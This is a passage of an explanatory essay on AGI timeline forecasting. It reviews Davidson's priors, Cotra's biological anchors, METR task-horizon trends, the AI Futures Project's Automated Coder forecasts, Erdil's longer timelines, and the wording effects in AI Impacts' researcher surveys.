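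With V at 300, the chance of AGI does not reach 50% until 2395, 369 years after 2026. That is not very different from the wait of about 500 years that many people expect when they find the forecasts too wild. Yet the same calculation gives a chance of about one in five by 2126. Someone can consistently expect to wait several centuries and still think a much shorter wait quite possible, especially if they are very unsure how hard the problem is.

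The start date matters less than it might seem. If serious attempts began only around 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power to match Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the chance by 2126 is 24% instead of 21%, with V at 300. If we instead count from 5000 BCE, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, and give every year equal weight, the chance drops to 1.3%. But technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so those years should count for less. When Davidson weighted years by their technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted for only about 139 modern ones. With that correction, the chance by 2126 is 16%.

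### Objections to the method

The choice of V matters far more. Raising V from 50 to 3,000, the lowest and highest values Davidson thought he could justify, lowers the chance of AGI by 2126 from 46% to 3%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the report, says the framework depends very heavily on this number, which comes from a subjective choice of comparisons. One commenter on its LessWrong copy called the method "useless", arguing that there is no clear-cut first attempt at AGI that could have a sensible probability.

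This is a fair criticism of the exact figures, but it applies to sceptics too. Anyone who gives AGI less than a 3% chance by 2126 because people have tried for 70 years and failed is implicitly using a V above 3,000. They would have had to believe in 1956, before any failures, that AGI would probably take more than 3,000 years. Seventy years of failure can't justify that belief, though some other argument might.

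Splitting AGI into parts is a more promising way to reach a low number. Suppose AGI needs three separate breakthroughs, none of which has happened yet, and success with one doesn't change the chance of the others. Davidson calculated that each would need a first-year chance of about 1/60 to keep his original 25% chance of AGI within the first hundred years. From the end of 2026, each breakthrough then has a 44% chance of happening by 2126, and the chance of all three is 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 8%. But the assumption that the breakthroughs are unrelated is doubtful, since AI systems have learned to translate, write software and recognise images with many of the same methods. If we instead know only that at least one part is missing, splitting AGI up slightly raises the chance for the coming decades, because it moves probability away from the earliest years, when success was least plausible.

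Davidson's method also deliberately leaves out nearly everything people know about AI. He warned in 2021 that this made his figures for the next few years too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. His imaginary hermit would learn that AGI had failed to arrive for another six years, and that there were more researchers and bigger computers, but not that AI now writes much of the software at leading AI companies.

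Nobody knows how well the method would have worked in the past. Davidson suggested applying it to technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, and checking whether about a fifth of those assigned a 20% chance arrived, but he left this to future research.

### How much evidence a forecast needs

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky lists Davidson's figures under the burden of proof, separately from the estimates he uses for his actual forecast. He is right to do so, because the figures help show how strong the evidence for a given date has to be, but can't establish when AGI will arrive.

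Davidson's 20% by 2100 means odds of 1 to 4, and Karnofsky's two-thirds means odds of 2 to 1, which is eight times as high. Moving from the first to the second takes evidence that is eight times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2100 as if it isn't. Evidence of that strength is fairly ordinary. A medical test provides it if it detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. If the prior were 1 in 10 million, as in the argument about the most important century, the evidence would have to be about 20 million times as likely to reach two-thirds.

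Forecasts of AGI within the next few years need stronger evidence. With V at 300, the chance of AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 is only about 1%. Raising that to an even chance, which is roughly Kokotajlo's forecast, would take evidence about 90 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. A count of failed years can't provide that, so the case for 2030 has to come from what AI systems can already do and how fast they are improving.

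## Extrapolating computing power and task length: forecasts of 2020 and 2026

Forecasters usually get a date from a rate of improvement by extending a trend until it reaches the threshold at which they expect transformative AI to become possible. The trend might be in computing power or in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. They can measure the trend up to the present, but they have to guess the threshold because nobody has built transformative AI yet.

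### Six guesses from biology

The best-known forecast of this kind in the early 2020s was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with the methods of 2020, then estimated when a developer could afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines such a model as a single AI model that would be transformative if people ran many copies of it.

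Because nobody knew how much computing transformative AI would need, Cotra based her estimates on six quantities from biology, which she called "anchors". The smallest is the computing that one brain does by age 32, about 10^24 FLOP using Carlsmith's central estimate. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more experience than children do.

The most expensive anchor is the computing that all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is

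10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

For the other four anchors, Cotra treated training as a matter of showing a model many examples:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Three of these anchors assume a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A second of experience is the amount of data a person takes in during one second, such as three or four words of text. The three anchors differ only in the length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon. This is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to plan a research programme might have to wait months. With examples of about 32 seconds, her median was 10^31 FLOP, which implies roughly 3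 × 10^13 examples.

The genome anchor also uses long examples, but assumes that the model needs only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Fewer parameters need fewer examples, so training costs much less. Cotra was sceptical, and tested the idea on an easier goal, a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. She thought this might take a tenth of a mouse's brain, and a mouse's genome is about as long as ours. The cost would then be

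10^11 × 3,600 × (7.5 × 10^8) ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about $2 million in 2020. Researchers could easily afford that and had tried to build such models, but none had succeeded.

The table shows Cotra's median for each anchor and the probability she gave it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
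| Short horizon | Examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Few parameters, examples of about 5 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Training costs more than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

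The medians span a factor of ten trillion. Cotra had also ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and lowered the probability of anything below 10^27. She reasoned that if so little computing were enough, some company would already have made a fortune from it.

### Turning a cost into a date

Cotra expected three trends to make these costs affordable. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that every two to three years better methods would halve the computing needed. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

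In a simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, the model becomes affordable around 2043. At Cotra's 2020 prices, $1 billion bought about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2025, cheaper chips would multiply that by four and better methods by another four, so the same money would do the work of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020. Reaching 3 × 10^34 takes another 24 doublings. Growth in spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, and falling prices and better methods add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, the 24 doublings take about 18 years from 2025.

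Cotra did this for every anchor, with a range of computing requirements for each, and combined the results. The chance of transformative AI came to about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She gave 2050 as her own median, a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision.

The choice of anchor matters less for a forecast about a century than the range of estimates suggests. If transformative AI requires a thousand times more computation than the medium-horizon estimate, the trends have to provide ten more doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, that takes about eight years, or twelve once spending has reached its limit. But the trends have to last, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that current chip technology can become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. A millionfold fall in the price of computation would therefore probably require a successor to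 that technology. Cotra also assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than the evolution anchor, so her probability for 2100 could not exceed 90%.

### The error in Cotra's forecast

Within two years, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that AI could be transformative with less ability than she had assumed, and that training on short examples might be enough. Progress had also been faster than she expected.

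By 2026, even 2040 was among the later forecasts in much of the debate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines where Cotra's forecast went wrong, using a 2025 review by John Crox that compared her assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing, although an earlier review, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, had called her $1 billion spending figure for 2025 too high. Her big mistake was expecting AI methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year.

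Cotra relied mainly on the same OpenAI result as Davidson, in which the computing needed for a given image-recognition score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached. But that score was already within reach in 2012, and later research found that methods improve much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. In 2022 a reader of her update asked whether newer data pointed to efficiency doubling every year, so there were early signs that her estimated rate of progress was too low.

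According to Crox's figures, the computing power used in training grew 3.6-fold a year and methods became 3 times as efficient each year. Together these make about 3.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3, so the 24 doublings in the simplified calculation take seven years instead of 18. Correcting only the figure for methods would shorten the wait to about ten years. Crox also put the measured rates into a 2023 version of the model, to which Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030.

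Astral Codex Ten takes this as a success for the method, since correcting one or two inputs gives an answer close to current forecasts. That is fair for the trends, but the agreement doesn't show that the anchors were right, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model and measured how much computing power it takes.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he objected that the amount of computing biology used is very weak evidence of how much a machine needs if it works differently. A new method could make the calculation irrelevant, just as nobody could have built a working aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the designs of the day. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that he had offered an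 even-odds bet on 2030.

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, compared the effects of better hardware and better software on computer chess. He estimated that with modern software, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But to match the programs of 2015, software matters far more, because the old programs hardly improve with more computing power.

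This supports both sides. Computing power was a good guide to progress in chess over a long period. But the value of a new method depends on the goal, and the old method may be unable to reach a goal far beyond current abilities with any amount of computing, in which case "the cost with 2020 methods" is not a meaningful number.

So far AI has progressed without the kind of break from existing methods that Yudkowsky had in mind. Developers have mostly built larger versions of the same sort of system, with predictable gains. The main exception is that, since about 2024, they have let models reason at length before answering. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then, which is a reason to expect transformative AI before Cotra's date whether or not her method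 works.

### METR's task time horizon

METR measures what AI systems can do, rather than the computing power that goes into them, by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, time skilled people as they do them, and then give the same tasks to AI systems. A "one-hour task" is one that takes a skilled person an hour, even if the AI finishes it in five minutes.

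AI systems succeed at most short tasks and fail at most long ones. For each system, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^s)

When the task length equals the horizon, the chance of success is one half, so this is the 50% time horizon. The number s measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, with a horizon of one hour and an s of 0.86, the system succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 12 minutes. The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons matters in practice, since an employee who failed at half of all one-hour jobs would soon be dismissed.

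METR first estimated in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) used newer data to estimate the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The table shows how long it takes to go from a one-hour horizon to longer ones.

| New horizon | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
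|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11 | 6.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 16.3 | 9.5 years | 5.4 years |

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days. It found that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. That is between eight and nine doublings, so the starting length must have been about 25 minutes. Redwood wasn't confident in extending the trend that far, because growth in computing power might slow down or progress might speed up.

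The kind of task also matters a lot. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of the year on software tasks that a computer can easily check. It still put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. If both forecasts are reasonable, a horizon of several years on well-specified software tasks is not enough to replace a research team. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) describes attempts to measure messier work, including a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

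Task length is little help in forecasting a whole century. At four months per doubling, a one-hour horizon would grow to an entire working life in under six years, and nobody can time a person on a longer task than that. A century of such growth would mean 300 doublings, a number with no practical meaning. So the trend has to end, or become impossible to measure, fairly soon. If it ends before AI becomes transformative, the earlier data don't show how long the delay will last.

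### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses such trends to forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. The main one is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's computer model estimates when AI will reach that point, and then how much faster AI research will go as AI does more of it.

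Until recently the group set the threshold as a time horizon. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his required 80% horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with faster growth in the horizon, it moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear which horizon would be enough, or whether any would. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. With steady four-month doublings, for instance, getting from an hour to a working year takes 44 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

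They therefore added two other methods. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an excess that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

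The threshold is easier to choose than a time horizon, but current uplift is hard to measure. In a survey at Anthropic in April 2026, employees' estimates of their uplift averaged 4. An earlier METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The next table keeps the threshold at 20 and varies the other two numbers.

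| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

The estimates of uplift are far apart, but the dates differ by only two years. As with Cotra's anchors, fast growth makes the starting point matter much less than the assumption that growth will continue.

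The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. The index was rising by 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow, and its central estimate is five- to sevenfold a year. It then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

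Each forecaster weighted the three methods and adjusted the result. These were their dates for the Automated Coder in August, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

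The forecasters disagree most about the late dates, which depend more on judgement than on any trend. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and for a shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's probability of nearly 90% by 2035 was too high, so he lowered it to 80%.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed its existing views. All three methods also assume that AI will keep improving at roughly its recent pace, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

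### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecasts again after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

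The group's main milestone in November was the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather use AI alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters' medians fall in 2027. Among the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

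Such a large surprise so soon suggests that something in the model was wrong, though events with a 4% chance do happen. The group looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion. Its new dates come partly from the same model and depend heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate.

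The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that people are drawing too much from them. The findings concern how far AI is automating AI research. They don't show that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce AI that beats top experts in every other field. Producing such AI may require data that is slow to collect. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

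Others have moved their forecasts earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants AI companies to pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Forecasts that extend trends have recently been too slow as well as too fast. In March 2025, Todd published figures for what AI would do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that they were too low.

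### Ege Erdil's case for decades

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks these trends track the wrong abilities. In an Epoch AI podcast recorded around spring 2025, he gave a median estimate of about 30 years until AI can do any job a person could do remotely. He expected it to take about 35 years for the economy to grow more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. His colleague Matthew Barnett, whose timelines were among the shortest at Epoch AI, expected that growth in 10 to 15 years.

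Erdil's main argument starts from chess. He estimated that chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing, counting improvements in software, to play at the level of a world champion as at that of an average club player. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use. Evolution therefore can't have done much to make people good at chess, and a machine can overtake them fairly easily. But almost everyone can handle objects, carry out a simple plan and change it when something goes wrong. Because people differ so little in these skills, Erdil thinks evolution has refined them heavily, which would make them much harder to reproduce.

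Progress at the time fit this view. In five years, AI had gone from very poor to among the best at competitive programming, but had improved much less at acting on its own. Anthropic's Claude needed about 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player what to do there. Erdil also doubted that automating mathematics or research would by itself transform the economy, since each is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks.

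Erdil had already shortened his timelines. In November 2023 his median for remote work had been 40 years, but he had since concluded that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and, more importantly to him, about revenue. He had expected leading AI companies to need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year, and now thought they would do it by 2028 or 2029. Barnett asked why he didn't shorten his timelines further right away if his revisions kept going in the same direction. Erdil answered that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias.

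The evidence since then has mostly favoured earlier dates, including by the measure Erdil trusted most. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year and had entered the $10 billion range, and that coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Erdil's argument about ordinary competence is harder to dismiss, because software is one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically. An AI manager that could run a café for a year without help would be better evidence against his argument than another record in programming.

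Even on Erdil's forecast, AI of this kind is likely within a century. If the yearly hazard were constant, a median of 30 years would imply a chance of about 2.3% each year and 90% over a hundred years. The chance over a century would be lower if the hazard fell after decades without success. Erdil said his timelines and Kokotajlo's differed by a factor of about ten, but most of that disagreement concerns the years before 2060.

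## One question, two answers: the surveys of AI researchers

The forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil come from people who have spent years on the question. To find out what the wider field expects, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People mostly quote these surveys for their dates, but the surveys also test how well experts judge long spans, because AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different wordings of nearly the same question. The wording would hardly matter if researchers had a settled view of when machines will be able to do all human work, but in 2023 it changed the answer by 69 years.

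### Every task and every occupation

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded to six conferences and journals, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered them $50 each. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 2,778 took part.

Each participant saw only some of the questions. A group of 1,714 forecast when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone termed "high-level machine intelligence" in the survey. Another 774 forecast when the same would be true of every occupation, or "full automation of labor". Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether automation would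 be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be the same as the date for tasks or a little earlier. In all three surveys it was much later. The table shows when the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Participants | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
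|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each researcher forecast only one of the two milestones, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should have made the groups alike, and the gap is far too large and consistent to come from chance differences between them.

In 2022 the researchers thought machines would probably be able to do every task in 38 years, but every occupation in 142. The same survey can therefore be used to show that AI experts did or did not expect machines to match people within a century, depending on which answer is cited.

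The distant dates also moved a lot. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by one year on average. The date by which AI could do every task came forward by 13 years, and the date for every occupation by 48. Each of these last two changes cut the remaining wait by about 35%. We would expect this if people judge distant dates by proportion, as they do on a logarithmic curve of felt time. But the pattern doesn't hold between 2016 and 2022, when the date for every task barely changed while the date for every occupation moved 28 years further away.

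### Naming a year or naming a chance

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the participants received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the chance reached each one. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance that it would happen within each one. Someone with a definite timeline in mind would describe the same probability curve either way.

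Researchers who named a year put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away, while those who named a probability put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same pattern. Grace and her colleagues don't know which form of the question gets more accurate answers, so they give the two equal weight.

The effect also appears for ordinary jobs, so it doesn't depend on the vagueness of a phrase like "every task". *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the answers about retail sales staff. Among researchers asked for a probability, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% chose 2043 or later.

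Combining the two milestones with the two forms gives four versions of the question. These are the median answers from 2023, before any statistical processing.

| Milestone | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | How long until the chance is 50%? | 20 years |
| Every task | What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |
| Every occupation | How long until the chance is 50%? | 70 years |
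| Every occupation | What is the chance within 50 years? | 10% |

We would conclude from the top row alone that researchers expected machines to outdo people at everything by about 2043, and from the bottom row alone that they thought this very unlikely even by 2073.

One possible cause is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% suggests that the event will happen and leaves no natural way to answer "probably never". Asking for a chance makes it easy to enter a low number, and at least half of those who gave a chance for every occupation within ten years entered zero. Round numbers are another sign that many people were guessing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for every occupation in the 2016 survey were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50%, and 200 years for 90%.

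### Turning the answers into one forecast

The published dates depend on two further steps. Each researcher gives only three points, for example a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to them, so that it can read off a chance for any year. It uses the gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, so the curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly. It then averages the curves:

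pooled chance by a given year = sum of all the researchers' chances for that year ÷ number of researchers

The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches one half. Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The raw answers for a 50% chance of every occupation average about 784,000 years.

The curve-fitting matters most for the distant dates. Researchers who named a chance for every occupation never answered about anything more than 50 years away, so a date like 2116 depends partly on extending their curves. For example, a researcher might have given the median answers of 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. If the yearly hazard stayed at its average over those 50 years, the chance would reach 50% after about 330 years. If the hazard kept rising as it does between the two answers, the chance would reach 50% after about 140 years. The researcher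 never said which they had in mind. The fitted curves also all eventually approach 100%, even for people who may think it will never happen.

Averaging has a large effect too. Suppose three researchers give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% for the same year. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%. Adamczewski found that opinions about occupations are polarised in this way, with one large group of researchers giving chances near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving chances near 100%. If a quarter of the curves stay close to zero, the average can't rise much above 75%, even if everyone else is certain. With the original method, the pooled chance for every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

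Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers using curves that pass through all three points, and used the median researcher's probability for each year instead of the average. He also treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Changing the curves made hardly any difference. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the average, and moderate confidence in combining tasks and occupations.

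He combined them mainly because readers otherwise pick one. He checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for either milestone, and six of those gave only the earlier date, the one for every task. AI Impacts had done the same in its first report on the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the question about occupations.

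A combined figure is harder to misuse, but it may not describe what many researchers believe. It gives a 50% chance by 2073, while the median researcher in the bottom row of the table gave a 10% chance by that year. Adamczewski recommends quoting two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and showing how widely researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. He accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable" because so much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded.

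### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and her colleagues write that they do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. An earlier version of their paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests several possibilities. A former AI Impacts employee goes through them in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and finds none completely satisfactory.

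Researchers may have understood "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts intended. They might have thought only of mental tasks, but included physical work when they thought about occupations. Or they might have pictured tasks as short and well defined, while a job also includes vague responsibilities that nobody has written down. The former employee thinks something like this is the most likely explanation.

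There is some evidence against the version about physical work. Before forecasting when machines could do every occupation, researchers named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. If they had mainly been thinking about the limits of robots, they would probably have named plumbers and electricians. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which includes physical work such as surgery, came third with 56. The narrow reading of "task" fits these answers better, since a scientist's work is hard to break into well-defined pieces.

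Some researchers may have forecast adoption despite the instructions, because "full automation of labor", unlike "high-level machine intelligence", sounds like a description of society rather than of a machine. If that explained the whole gap, they would be expecting employers to keep hiring people for around 70 years after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Economists do expect slow adoption, but 70 years is as long as electrification took, and these machines would already be cheaper than the workers.

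The instructions also differed, because only the researchers who forecast every task were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could produce a large gap if the others expected a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, which didn't set AI back by decades, but most participants probably didn't read the wording that closely.

Another possibility is that the examples researchers considered first influenced their forecasts. Before forecasting when AI could do every task, they considered four tasks from a list of 39, most of which they expected within ten years. Before forecasting when every occupation could be automated, they considered truck drivers, retail sales staff, surgeons and AI researchers, and then a job that would be among the last automated. They expected AI to take longer to replace surgeons and AI researchers than to do any of the 39 tasks. Thinking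 about these hard cases first may have led them to give a later date for every occupation. The former employee suggests testing this with existing data. AI Impacts chose each person's four tasks at random, so if the examples matter, people who got harder ones should have given later dates for AI doing every task.

A reader of the post proposed a more psychological explanation. Full automation would cover every occupation, including chief executives and political leaders, so a date for it is also a date by which machines could run the world. Some researchers may put that date far away because they are reluctant to accept this. If so, some people who build AI also find transformative AI too wild. This is a guess that nobody has tested.

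All these explanations assume that researchers had a definite belief and applied it to different events. They don't easily explain why answers depend on whether the question names a year or a chance, because the event is the same. That effect alone doubles the wait, so many researchers probably had no stable belief about the date and formed one as they answered. The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, nearly a factor of four (24 years against 93). Researchers without stable beliefs are probably easier to influence, so the different associations of "task" and "occupation" change their answers.

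A follow-up survey in 2019 gives slight evidence that researchers' forecasts are stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that some of the 2016 participants answered again, and their pooled date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change in such a small group. Newly recruited researchers gave 2060. Repeating the question three years later, partly to different people, changed the answer much less than asking about occupations instead of tasks did.

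Another result favours the earlier dates. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the rest would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years they forecast for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. But their estimates of the fraction covered are partly guesses about how much remains.

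### Who took part

The most common criticism of the 2023 survey is that only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, similarly warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

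Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that a response rate around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and that another group's recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. AI Impacts showed most questions to only a random 5 to 50% of participants, which led some critics to think that participants had skipped most of them. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

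Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84% of it. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to manage every task about 11 years earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. In her strongest check, which concerned risk rather than timelines, Grace set aside everyone who had thought much about the social effects of very capable AI, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster stayed at 5%. That is good evidence that worried researchers didn't drive the answers about risk, but it doesn't show whether people with short timelines were more willing to take part.

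However serious this bias is, it can't explain the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations, because the volunteers were randomly assigned to the two groups.

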